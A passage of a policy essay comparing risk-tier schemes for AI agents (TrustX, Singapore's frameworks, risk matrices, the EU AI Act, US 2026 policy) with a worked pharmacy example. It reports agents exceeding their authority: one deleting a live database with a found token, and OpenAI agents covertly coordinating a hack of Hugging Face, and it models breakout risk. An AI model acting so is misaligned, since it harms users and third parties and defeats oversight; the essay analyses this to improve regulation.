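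TrustX's bottom tier is nearly empty, which is also COCIR's complaint about class I under Rule 11. None of the paper's seven examples is in Tier 1, and four are in Tier 3. Even a coding tool that only suggests text is in Tier 2, because it remembers the session and may see confidential code, although another table in the paper lists Tier 1 as the expected tier for such tools. TrustX defends its strictness by arguing that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one, and that an early warning gives developers time to add safeguards. Those are fair reasons to treat dangerous agents strictly, but they don't explain why a tool that only suggests text should be rated above Tier 1.

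The paper describes its scores as illustrative and notes that users may interpret the dimensions differently. It reports no validation, such as a comparison between independent assessors or with later incidents. The Responsible AI Institute, where its authors work, offers TrustX to paying members, checks their controls and issues badges to those that pass. The institute therefore has some interest in a scheme under which most agents need checking. It plans to test its criteria with members on real use cases in finance, which may provide more evidence. It has also promised a free public edition of the underlying registry.

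### Singapore's two frameworks

GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, has developed the Agentic Risk & Capability framework, which also abbreviates to ARC but works quite differently. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, start with what an agent consists of:

- its components, which are the model, tools, instructions and memory;
- its design, including how several agents connect, who has access to what, and what the system logs;
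- its capabilities, meaning actions it can carry out autonomously, such as running code or making business transactions.

Each of these brings risks from a shared register, and each risk comes with recommended controls. The organisation rates every risk's impact and likelihood from 1 to 5, and has to deal with those that reach the minimums it has set for both. A hypothetical research agent has 38 applicable risks, of which ten reach both minimums, and these lead to 17 controls. A hypothetical coding agent has 48, of which 25 reach both minimums, partly because its company chose a lower minimum for likelihood.

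The result is a list of controls rather than a tier. This is an advantage over TrustX, because an agent that handles sensitive data gets controls for data rather than every control meant for a high-risk agent. The register also includes risks from the model itself, such as poor alignment with instructions, which TrustX's dimensions don't measure.

Requiring a risk to meet both minimums is a weakness, however. Suppose a pharmacy rates an unauthorised renewal 5 for impact and 3 for likelihood. Under the research agent's minimums of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, the pharmacy could leave that risk without controls, but would have to address a moderate harm rated 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood. A regulator would need to set the minimums itself and ensure that a low likelihood doesn't exempt a risk with catastrophic impact from controls.

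A mistake in the agent's description can also make the ratings wrong. Khoo and colleagues rate the impact of the coding agent deleting a database as 3 out of 5 because the agent works only in a staging environment. PocketOS's agent was also working in a staging environment, but it found a token that gave it access to the live system.

IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, takes a looser approach in its own framework. It separates factors that affect the impact of a failure from those that affect its likelihood:

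| Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|
| Domain and use case | Autonomy |
| Access to sensitive data | Complexity of the task |
| Access to external systems | Exposure to external systems |
| Scope of actions | Use of an outside supplier's agent |
| Reversibility | Complexity of the whole system |

IMDA gives no weights, formula or tiers, so two companies could rate every factor alike and still treat the same agent differently. It leaves companies to build their own schemes, and its case studies describe some of them. The pharmaceutical company MSD, for instance, has five levels of agency. Agents at the lowest level get a light review, and those at the highest are subject to technical enforcement while they run.

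Another of them, the automation company Dayos, used its scheme on an agent for its internal IT requests. Before launch, Dayos scored each type of request on how severe a mistake would be, whether it could be reversed and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent closes Tier 1 requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For Tier 2 requests, such as a failed connection between systems, it proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. It doesn't work on Tier 3 requests, which include security changes. Tiers 1, 2 and 3 account for 60%, 30% and 10% of requests.

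Dayos's scheme differs from TrustX in two useful ways. It assigns tiers to actions, so one agent can work under three sets of rules, and one dangerous action doesn't put the same agent's password resets in the top tier. It also rates the action before it sets how much autonomy to allow, whereas TrustX includes autonomy in the scores. Rating the action first is closer to N81's advice to assess the danger before adding controls.

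None of these frameworks is binding. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, compliance with IMDA's framework is voluntary, though organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. GovTech's framework is for organisations' own governance teams, and Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that it has not been empirically evaluated. Dayos offers the best evidence from a working agent. Its case study reports savings of $121,000 a year in licence fees, but not how often the agent made mistakes or whether two assessors would have chosen the same tiers.

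### The criticism of risk matrices

GovTech's ratings of impact and likelihood resemble a *risk matrix*, a grid that assigns a level of risk to each combination of likelihood and severity. Cox (2008) argued in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that such grids can rank risks wrongly and sometimes do worse than chance.

A small grid shows how. Suppose it counts a yearly chance of failure above 50% as high, and a loss above £500,000 as high. Two highs make a high risk, one makes a medium risk and none makes a low risk. Now compare two agents, with invented numbers:

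| Agent | Chance of failure | Loss | Level on the grid | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent | 65% | £100,000 | Medium | £65,000 |
| Refund agent | 40% | £350,000 | Low | £140,000 |

The grid ranks the invoice agent higher, although its expected loss is less than half the refund agent's. This isn't just an unlucky pair. Both agents fit a pattern in which larger losses are less likely:

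chance of failure = 0.75 − loss in millions of pounds

Every agent on this line rated medium has an expected loss below £125,000, and every agent rated low has one between £125,000 and about £141,000. The grid therefore ranks any medium-low pair in the wrong order, which is worse than a coin toss that would identify the riskier agent half the time.

One cell can contain very different risks because its edges are straight, while points with the same expected loss lie on a curve. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) works through Cox's proof that only one pattern of three colours on a three-by-three grid meets some modest conditions, such as that any risk in the top colour must be greater than any in the bottom colour. In that pattern, every cell in the least likely column or the least severe row gets the bottom colour, and only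 the opposite corner gets the top one.

Given that result, a grid that tracks expected loss must treat a very unlikely disaster as a low risk, while a gate that puts every agent that could cause irreversible harm in the top tier treats it as a high one. The gate is still defensible if the regulator considers a disaster worse than its expected loss suggests, or if nobody can estimate the disaster's probability, which is the reason the IMDRF gave for assuming that software will fail. But a regulator who uses such a gate should admit that the tiers no longer rank agents by expected harm.

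#### How serious the problem is in practice

Cox's reversal requires severe events to be rarer than mild ones, as they often are because people work hardest to prevent disasters. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, looked for the reversal in Canadian data on twelve infections that blood transfusions can transmit. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), yet every infection the grid rated medium posed a greater risk than any it rated low. The low category, however, included risks that differed by a factor of 1,000.

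Vatanpour and colleagues found a reversal only after generating extra cases from a curve fitted to the data. Two of these cases rated medium but had a smaller calculated risk than a real virus that rated low. The researchers concluded that people should keep using matrices to inform decisions, but not to drive them. A legal tier drives decisions, so this argument supports using matrices in an internal workshop better than it supports a regulator using them.

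Other replies also concern modest uses. Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, finds matrices effective for getting quick results from a workshop and for presenting data, but accepts that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings. Talbot also repeats Cox's estimate that a typical matrix may correctly compare fewer than 10% of random pairs of hazards. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) qualify the claim about presentation in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, which found in two online experiments with 2,699 participants that matrices were not always better than text.

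Companies do make the mistakes that Cox warned about. A review of oil industry papers in JPT found that most coloured their grids inconsistently, with some red cells less risky than yellow ones. Better design would fix this. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) goes further and derives warning levels from probability forecasts of a hazard's severity, so that forecasters can check the warnings against what happens. Regulators of AI agents would first need failure rates accurate enough to make such forecasts.

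*The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, from the EU's food safety regulator, says that a table that fixes the result for each combination of ratings can at least make assessments more consistent and transparent. It adds that tables become cumbersome with more than two inputs. A complete table for TrustX's dimensions would need 531,441 cells, so a scheme with that many ratings has to use a formula, which makes it harder to see why an agent got its tier.

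### The pharmacy's three deployments

The pharmacy example shows how far the rules diverge. Assume that patients have a serious condition and that each deployment reads their records but keeps no memory between requests. Deployment B needs two columns, for the versions with and without a connection to the ordering system. One reasonable set of TrustX scores is:

| Dimension | A. Summarises | B. Recommends, no connection | B. Sends after a click | C. Renews alone |
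|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Action authority | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| System reach | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Reversibility | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Data sensitivity | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Data egress paths | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| The other six, at 1 each | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| **Total** | **14** | **14** | **20** | **22** |

The score of 3 for reversibility assumes the worst case, in which the patient takes the wrong tablets before anyone notices.

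A regulator that assigned tiers by total score alone would need a second cut-off, because TrustX doesn't set an average score for Tier 3. Suppose the middle tier starts at an average of 1.5 (a total of 18) and the top tier at 2.5 (a total of 30). An agent could then score 3 on eight of the twelve dimensions and still be in the middle tier.

For gates, suppose the regulator adopts these:

1. An agent is in the high tier if it can take an action that may cause serious or irreversible harm before a qualified person has reviewed that case.
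2. Otherwise, it is in the medium tier if it recommends such an action or can take it after approval.
3. All other agents are in the low tier.

An approval counts only if the agent can't switch it off and the reviewer has enough time. The three rules then give these results:

| Rule | A | B, no connection | B, after a click | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Highest score, as in TrustX | High | High | High | High |
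| Gates | Low | Medium | Medium, or high if the approval doesn't count | High |

When the ratings are added, removing the pharmacist's approval raises the total only from 20 to 22, so the tier doesn't change. TrustX puts all four versions in Tier 3 because they all read health records. That may be right for privacy, since even a summary can leak, but it gives the pharmacy no reason to choose B over C. TrustX also can't distinguish A from the unconnected B, because the rubric gives read-only and advisory agents the same score for action authority. N12's grid, which amounts to a sum with a floor, separates summarising, recommending and renewing because it has only two scales and one of them measures this difference.

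The gates separate the deployments best, but this is weak evidence for them because anyone who writes gates with the pharmacy in mind will get sensible answers for it. They also put A in the low tier, even though a summary that omits a drug could mislead the pharmacist. A fairer test would be to write the gates first and then have several assessors apply them to agents the drafters had never seen.

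A simpler improvement to TrustX would be for health records to trigger privacy controls directly, as in GovTech's framework, without the data score also determining who must check the agent before launch. Gates for authority, review and severity could determine that instead. Dayos's questions lead to a similar result for renewals. A wrong renewal is at least moderately severe and only partly reversible, so Dayos would require a person's approval or keep the agent off the task, which would rule out C.

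### When to classify again

A tier describes an agent on the day of the assessment, while its owner can add a tool the next morning. TrustX calls for a new assessment after changes in an agent's capabilities, tools or deployment context, including new integrations and wider access to data. IMDA's list of triggers also includes model updates, unusual behaviour, worse performance and new legal requirements. For the pharmacy, a workable set might be:

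| Change | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | B gains a connection to the ordering system | New tier before anyone uses the connection |
| Permission | The agent may renew a blood thinner, or send without approval | New tier before the change takes effect |
| Data | The agent starts to read patients' emails | New tier first, because emails may contain hidden instructions |
| Instructions | "Follow the checklist" becomes "use your judgement" | New rating for autonomy |
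| Model | The supplier replaces the model | Repeat the safety tests, and assign a new tier if the agent does worse or can do something new |
| Workload | The same pharmacist has to review twice as many requests | New check on whether the approval still counts |

Changes that only reduce an agent's powers can take effect at once, but the agent moves to the lower tier only after a check. Making the pharmacy wait for permission to disconnect a dangerous tool would do harm.

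IMDA suggests a lighter review for minor changes, such as refinements to a prompt, and a full review for changes to the model or to autonomy. But it also explains that an agent's autonomy depends mainly on its instructions and on how closely people are involved, so a one-line edit to a prompt can change the agent's autonomy. Reviewers should judge even a short edit by what the agent may now decide.

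Small changes can also add up. A pharmacy that adds one drug a month may never make a change that looks important, yet after a year the agent could be renewing a very different set of drugs. Each version should be compared with the one that last received a tier, not with the previous month's.

Discovering a previously unknown permission should count as a trigger even if nothing has changed, as should an incident or a near miss. PocketOS's token could delete the database from the day Crane created it, so a rule triggered only by changes would have missed it. Software can detect some new connections automatically. In another of IMDA's case studies, Tencent's coding agent runs a trust check when a user first connects it to a new server of outside tools.

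A change of model is the hardest reassessment trigger to handle. Repeating the TrustX assessment would usually give the same tier, because none of the twelve dimensions measures how often the agent is wrong. Safety tests could reveal a difference, but they would take a lot of work. If 1,000 pharmacies used the same model and its supplier replaced it every two months, the pharmacies would have to run 6,000 sets of tests a year between them, and much of that work would repeat the same checks on the same model.

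## General-purpose agents and the case for classing the model

If a thousand pharmacies run their agents on the same model, one organisation could test the model for all of them, and each pharmacy would only need to check what depends on its own tools, staff and patients. A scheme that classifies only deployments has no rule that applies to the model, so a regulator could not use it to require the shared test. A rule for the model is worth having if the model adds risks that the deployment ratings miss.

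General-purpose agents make the problem harder, because classification by intended use assumes that a product has a fairly specific one.

### Agents sold for any task

Suppose a company sells an office agent that can work on any website its customer can use. One customer has it book meeting rooms, and another has it rank job applicants. A highest-use rule like N12's sets the tier by the most dangerous possible use, so this agent and nearly all its competitors go into the top tier. The customer who only books rooms then pays for checks designed for hiring. A declared-use rule lets the company exclude hiring in its terms of use and claim the bottom tier, although disclaimers often don't change what customers do.

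The EU's AI Act falls between the two. The main guide to it is the European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (19 May 2026). If a product's materials present it as broadly useful and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission treats those uses as part of its intended purpose, especially when they are feasible and foreseeable. The agent is then classed as high-risk. To avoid this, the company has to exclude those uses clearly and concretely, and its advertising, examples and technical documents have to be consistent with the exclusion. For example, excluding recruitment in the terms of service isn't enough if the sales brochure shows the agent ranking job applicants.

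This improves on both simple rules, but it still relies on how a company describes its agent. A company could consistently describe its agent as an office assistant while leaving it fully able to rank applicants. Under the draft's general principles, that description seems to be enough, even without a technical block on ranking. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, the final guidelines should be published by the end of the year.

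### High-risk uses in the AI Act

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act for either of two reasons:

- **It belongs to a regulated product.** The system is a product, or a safety component of one, under EU laws that the Act lists, and those laws require an outside check before sale.
- **It has a listed use.** Its intended purpose is one of the uses in the Act's Annex III, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

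Medical device law is on the first list, so disputes about Rule 11 also affect which agents are high-risk under the AI Act. If an assessor moves a pharmacy agent from class I to class IIa, the agent needs assessment by a notified body and therefore becomes high-risk, unless the pending reform of device law changes this link.

The second list sorts uses by field and by what is at stake for people, and takes little account of action authority. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database was editing software for car rental firms, which is in none of the eight areas, so it would probably not have been high-risk, whatever its token allowed it to do. The list is also exhaustive, and the Commission can add a use only through a formal procedure. The Act classifies by deployment in one sense, but it would miss some of the agents that most need a high tier.

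The European Commission also doesn't lower an agent's risk tier because a person approves its actions. An agent that recommends which applicants to reject and one that rejects them itself are both high-risk, because a person's involvement doesn't change the system's purpose. This agrees with N81's approach and stops companies from getting a lower tier by having people approve decisions without reading them, but it also denies a lower tier to employers who keep a person in charge. The Act requires human oversight of every high-risk system.

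#### The exemption for minor tasks

A system with a listed use can still escape the high-risk tier if it does only one of these minor tasks:

- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents by type or finding duplicates;
- improving finished human work without changing its conclusion;
- detecting patterns in past human decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing those decisions unless a person properly reviews them;
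- preparing for an assessment, for example by indexing files or looking up the relevant law.

The system's maker decides for itself whether the exemption applies. It never applies to a system that profiles people, which means evaluating personal aspects such as their health, work performance or finances.

In one of the Commission's examples, software that handles visa applications can stay exempt while scanning documents, putting them in fixed folders and marking exact duplicates. It loses the exemption if it labels a document "useful" or "less useful", hides a document, or suggests a next step. On this reasoning, even summarizing the documents could end the exemption, since writing a summary means deciding what is useful enough to include. A system that gives a specific recommendation about a case is clearly outside the exemption.

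If the same rules applied to pharmacies, deployment A might be exempt, but B and C would always share a tier. N12 and the gates from the previous section separate B and C.

The Commission is stricter about linked agents. It would judge a group of agents as one system if they jointly serve a high-risk purpose, and an agent with a minor task would lose its exemption in such a group. This would cover the pharmacy that splits its agent into three, although the test is the group's joint purpose, not its combined permissions.

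#### Customers who change the purpose

The Act distinguishes a *provider*, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, from a *deployer*, which uses it. If a deployer gives a high-risk purpose to an agent that was not high-risk, the deployer takes on the provider's duties. An employer who buys the office assistant and has it rank applicants therefore becomes responsible for documenting and testing a high-risk hiring system.

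This puts the duty on the party that created the risk, which seems right in principle, but the employer may know very little about the agent. Article 25 generally requires the original provider to hand over the necessary information, but it exempts a provider that clearly prohibited turning its system into a high-risk one. The prohibition that keeps the provider's own tier low can therefore also release it from helping a customer who ignores it.

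The transfer also depends on a change of purpose. A customer who connects the office assistant to the company's bank account, but still uses it for office work, may make it much more dangerous without becoming its provider.

### How many systems have an unclear tier

In March 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the Act, the German organisation appliedAI reported in *AI Act* (2023) that it had classified 106 AI systems that companies use. It found 18% to be high-risk and 42% low-risk, but could not classify the other 40%, so the share of high-risk systems could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. The unclear cases concerned critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement.

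These figures are now out of date. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* acknowledges that the analysis did not consider the exemption for minor tasks, and that some cases were unclear only because the assessors lacked details about the system.

*Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a newer study by the appliedAI Institute for Europe, classified 628 German AI startups under the final Act, each by its riskiest use. The researchers combined legal expertise, classification by a language model and manual checks, but couldn't settle the class of 69 startups (11%). Of the other 559, 25.4% were high-risk, 26.3% had only transparency duties and 48.3% were low-risk. Depending on where the 69 belong, the high-risk share of all 628 is between 23% and 34%.

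That range is much narrower than in 2023, but the two samples differ too much to attribute the improvement to the final wording. The low share of unclear cases suggests that people can apply a use-based rule to most ordinary products, though it doesn't show that separate assessors would agree. Because startups tend to sell products for a particular purpose, the study is less informative about general-purpose agents.

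### The Act's separate tier for models

The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act had no chapter on general-purpose models. The Parliament and the member states added one, and the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) describes the resulting law as regulating AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

Developers of all such models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training data, with some exceptions for open-source models. Models with "high-impact capabilities" form a higher tier. Their developers must also test for dangerous behaviour, reduce risks that could spread across the EU, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

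Under Article 51, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. A common approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text the model learns from. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the threshold. Training one with 70 billion parameters on the same text takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴, which is below it.

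The threshold creates only a presumption. A developer can argue that its model is less dangerous than the compute suggests, and the Commission can put a smaller model in the higher tier. When it does so, it may consider the model's autonomy, its access to tools and its number of business users. Even the EU's model tier therefore takes some account of deployment.

#### What applies now

The 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. They postponed the high-risk rules but not the rules for models:

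| Part of the Act | Date |
|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | In force since 2 August 2025, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027, postponed from August 2026 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028, postponed from August 2027 |

The EU designed its law around uses, but for at least another year its rules for models will be in force without its rules for high-risk uses. The high-risk rules are delayed partly because technical standards are lacking. By October 2026, the European Parliamentary Research Service listed only one finished standard, for companies' quality management. A practical drawback of classifying by use is that requirements for hiring software, border checks and power grids take a long time to write.

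The rules for general-purpose AI models also have gaps. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that companies find the technical distinctions behind the rules hard to interpret, and that the Commission's AI Office has mostly relied on talks with companies. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendments expand the office's enforcement role. In November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

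#### Official guidance on agents

The Act doesn't define an AI agent. The European Commission's official Q&A, *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, describes an agent as something that takes in information from its environment and acts on it. ECIJA's *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026) explains that the Act still covers agents because they typically combine a general-purpose model with some form of interface, which makes them AI systems.

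An agent can therefore be subject to both sets of rules, with different companies responsible for each. The Agentic AI Foundation's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* warns companies that a model developer's compliance doesn't cover the agents they build on the model. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that the law already addresses agents' risks in principle, but that agents' planning and tool use amplify those risks enough to need separate analysis.

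### Arguments for classing the model

#### Dangerous knowledge travels with the model

Some models can find serious weaknesses in software. An agent with such a model and no tools would score very low for action authority, because it can only write text. But its user can carry out an attack it describes, and a rating based only on the agent's own permitted actions doesn't account for that risk.

US policymakers have accepted this argument. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates a remarkable shift in their debate to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's unprecedented cyber capabilities.

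A deployment rule that requires companies to filter dangerous answers may work for a model that customers reach through the developer's own service, but it fails once the developer publishes the model's *weights*, the trained parameters that let anyone run a copy. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control at that moment. A criminal can run a private copy without the filter and is unlikely to register it as a high-risk deployment, so for this kind of harm the check has to come before the weights are public.

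#### One flaw reaches every deployment

Pharmacies that share a model can all fail together. A model tier would require somebody to look for shared flaws and warn every customer. The AI Act partly accounts for this problem, since the Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market when it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

This is a good argument for central testing, but a rule meant to catch shared failures should also cover widely used hosts and tools, such as Railway's interface.

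#### A few developers are easier to check

Suppose, as before, that a supplier replaces its model every two months and 1,000 pharmacies repeat their tests each time. Suppose also that each pharmacy spends ten hours on a round of tests, eight of them on questions with the same answer in every pharmacy, such as whether the model invents drug names.

| Who tests the model | Hours on shared questions | Hours on local questions | Total hours a year |
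|---|---|---|---|
| Every pharmacy | 48,000 | 12,000 | 60,000 |
| One central body | 48 | 12,000 | 12,048 |

Even if the central body spent 100 times as long on each model, the total would be only 16,800 hours. The saving comes entirely from the shared questions, and someone still has to answer the local ones.

The number of developers is also manageable for now. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five companies with the most advanced models. It suggests that government assessments could be faster and more independent than those by a new industry of private assessors. But it warns that requiring an assessment of every release would achieve little unless the US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has the staff and tools to keep up.

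#### Agents can exceed their authority

Assigning a deployment to a risk tier assumes that the agent's permissions limit what it does. An incident in July 2026 gave good reason to doubt this. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the non-profit evaluator METR, OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, investigated at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days.

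The agents were working on a cybersecurity test, so the incident doesn't show how often a pharmacy agent would do anything similar. But The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

A supporter of deployment tiers could reply that the containment was at fault and that a good inspector would have tested it. That is partly right, since action authority includes what an agent is technically able to do. But what an agent is able to do also depends on the model. A stronger model may quickly use a gap in the containment that a weak model would never find, which gives it more real authority under the same permissions. METR seems to accept that both the model and the deployment matter, because it wants investigators to ask how the agents' motives arose both from their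 training and from the conditions of their deployment.

### When a better model makes an agent more dangerous

A simple model separates ordinary mistakes from harm outside an agent's permissions:

expected yearly harm = harm within permissions + e × harm outside them

Here e is the yearly chance that the agent exceeds its authority in a seriously harmful way. Setting a tier by permissions alone means assuming that e is zero, or at least the same for every model.

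The following numbers are invented. Suppose a serious breakout would cost £100 million, and that the chance is one in a million for a weaker model and one in 10,000 for a stronger one. Suppose also that the stronger model makes only a fifth as many ordinary mistakes:

| Deployment | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| A. Summarises | £1,000 + £100 = £1,100 | £200 + £10,000 = £10,200 |
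| C. Renews alone | £50,000 + £100 = £50,100 | £10,000 + £10,000 = £20,000 |

Switching to the stronger model makes deployment A about nine times as harmful but cuts the harm from C by more than half. Classifying by deployment alone puts both versions of A in the same tier, while classifying by model alone ranks C with the stronger model above C with the weaker one, even though the stronger model makes C less harmful.

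The table assumes that both deployments are equally easy to break out of, but a pharmacy could make A harder to break out of by isolating it properly. If isolation cut the stronger model's chance of a breakout to one in a million, A would cost only £300 a year. The fourth premise, that the model adds little risk the ratings miss, therefore holds when e is small enough that ordinary mistakes account for most of the risk. Nobody can yet estimate e well, and the breakouts so far suggest that regulators shouldn't assume it is negligible for the most capable models.

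### Why a model tier is not enough

Training compute is an attractive criterion because a developer can calculate it before training ends, and an inspector can check it without having to settle what counts as dangerous. But it is a poor measure of danger. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year, an ability that takes 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train today will take 5 × 10²⁴ in three years, which is below the EU's threshold. Training compute also excludes the computation that many models use while they work on a problem, which can make them considerably more capable.

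Regulators could class models by testing for dangerous abilities instead of by compute, as the US government has begun to do. Tests are a better criterion but a less stable one, because the results depend on how hard the testers try and which tools they give the model. A test without tools might miss an ability that appears when a customer connects them.

A model tier can also burden harmless uses, and how much depends on who has the duties. If every user of a high-tier model needed an outside check, a pharmacy that only summarises notes would face the same procedure as one whose agent prescribes. If only the developer had extra duties, the pharmacy would pay a slightly higher price, which is much easier to defend.

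The hardest objection to answer seems to be that rules about models do not settle what permissions an agent should have. If a government had thoroughly tested the model that deleted PocketOS's database and found it acceptable, the token would still have been in the file, Railway would still have accepted a deletion without confirmation, and the agent could still have made the same bad decision. A model that has been safe in many deployments can still do serious damage if its owner gives it the wrong password.

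### Experiments that separate the model from its permissions

Researchers can see how much risk comes from the model and how much from the controls by holding one fixed and changing the other. Two studies from earlier sections can serve this purpose, though neither was designed to.

Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded agent runs and changed only the approval rule. This raised the share of traceable attacks caught before the harmful action from 62% to 100%. But a live agent might try another route after an action is blocked, which a recording can't show.

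Weissman and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Llama-3 the same task and instructions, so the two systems would have looked the same on a deployment form. In emergencies, however, GPT-4 gave device-like advice about twice as often as Llama-3.

In their results for the "desperate intern", adding the examples from FDA guidance lowered GPT-4's share of device-like advice by 12 percentage points but raised Llama-3's by 40. Neither model tiers nor deployment tiers capture this difference.

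The change for GPT-4 is only three responses out of 25 and could easily be chance. The increase for Llama-3 is harder to dismiss, even though the 25 responses come from only five scenarios. If a safeguard helps with one model and backfires with another, a regulator can't rate the model and the safeguard separately and combine the scores, so somebody has to test them together.

These models had no tools, however, and Waghmare and Sufi's agents all ran on one model. A more useful experiment would give several models the same tasks under several sets of permissions, and count the harmful actions each model attempts and completes under each set. Serious errors may be rare, so the experiment would have to be large. To have a 95% chance of seeing an error that happens once in 1,000 runs, researchers need about 3,000 runs for each combination of model and permissions. Testing three models under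 three sets of permissions would take about 27,000 runs. That is a lot for one pharmacy, but probably not for a government or a large developer, because the runs can use simulated patients.

### The United States moves towards the model

US policy in 2026 concentrated on models. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. According to Reddy's *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order instructs security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. Developers can then ask whether an unreleased model qualifies for the government's framework. Qualification therefore depends on tested ability rather than compute.

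The order rules out mandatory licensing. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the order still creates a government measure of when a model has become dangerous, which a mandatory system would need. Reddy reports that within weeks the government had used the voluntary system to shape the release of two of the most powerful models. Officials took a separate action against Anthropic, using an export-control letter that the law professor Rozenshtein criticised as "standardless".

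According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In an October Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, Conner (2026) wrote that outsiders still didn't know, among other things, which models the framework covers. Secrecy may be reasonable for the test questions, since a developer could otherwise train a model to answer them. It is harder to justify for the criteria, because companies can't prepare for a tier without knowing who is in it.

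#### Bills in Congress

The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from June, would apply to large developers instead of particular models. ArcaMax reports that companies with over $500 million in revenue the previous year would have to publish safety frameworks. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* adds that for three years the draft would override state laws that specifically regulate model development. Laws about use, such as Utah's draft on clinical AI, would presumably survive. This would resemble the division of federal and state responsibilities in medicine.

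In September a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the Senate for binding standards and independent evaluations of advanced models before companies deploy them, even internally. The Hugging Face incident shows why internal use matters, because a tier that applies only once a model is sold would not have covered OpenAI's own agents.

By December there were three more serious bills, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article for Transformer. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

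| Bill | Who tests the model | Distinctive rule |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | The government has to approve an advanced model before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, and limits on how fast capabilities may grow |

None of these rules would put the pharmacy's A, B and C in different tiers. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to covering deployments, because it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. That could help people like the rental firms' customers in the PocketOS incident. It might also make a developer pay for harm caused by permissions a customer carelessly granted, whereas Utah's draft ties liability to the practical ability to configure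 or disable the system. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem.

### Ways to combine the two tiers

A regulator who wants to classify both the model and the deployment has to decide how one affects the other. Suppose the pharmacy uses a highly capable model, and the gates put A in the low tier, B in the medium tier and C in the high tier, assuming that B's approvals are genuine. The main options give these results:

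| Scheme | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment alone | Low | Medium | High |
| Model alone | High | High | High |
| Model sets a minimum, here medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| Separate duties for developer and pharmacy | Low | Medium | High |
| Model tests limit permissions | Low, with isolation | Medium, with isolation | Forbidden until the model passes tests for acting alone |

A minimum tier is easy to apply, but it raises the burden on A without addressing why a capable model might be dangerous there. For example, extra paperwork at the pharmacy would not prevent an agent from breaking out.

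Separate duties, roughly the EU's approach, assign each task to the party best able to do it. The developer tests for dangerous knowledge and shared flaws, and the pharmacy controls permissions and review. The weakness is that each depends on information from the other. The pharmacy needs the developer's test results, and the developer needs reports of failures in pharmacies. Under Article 25, that information can stop flowing just when a customer starts using an agent for something riskier.

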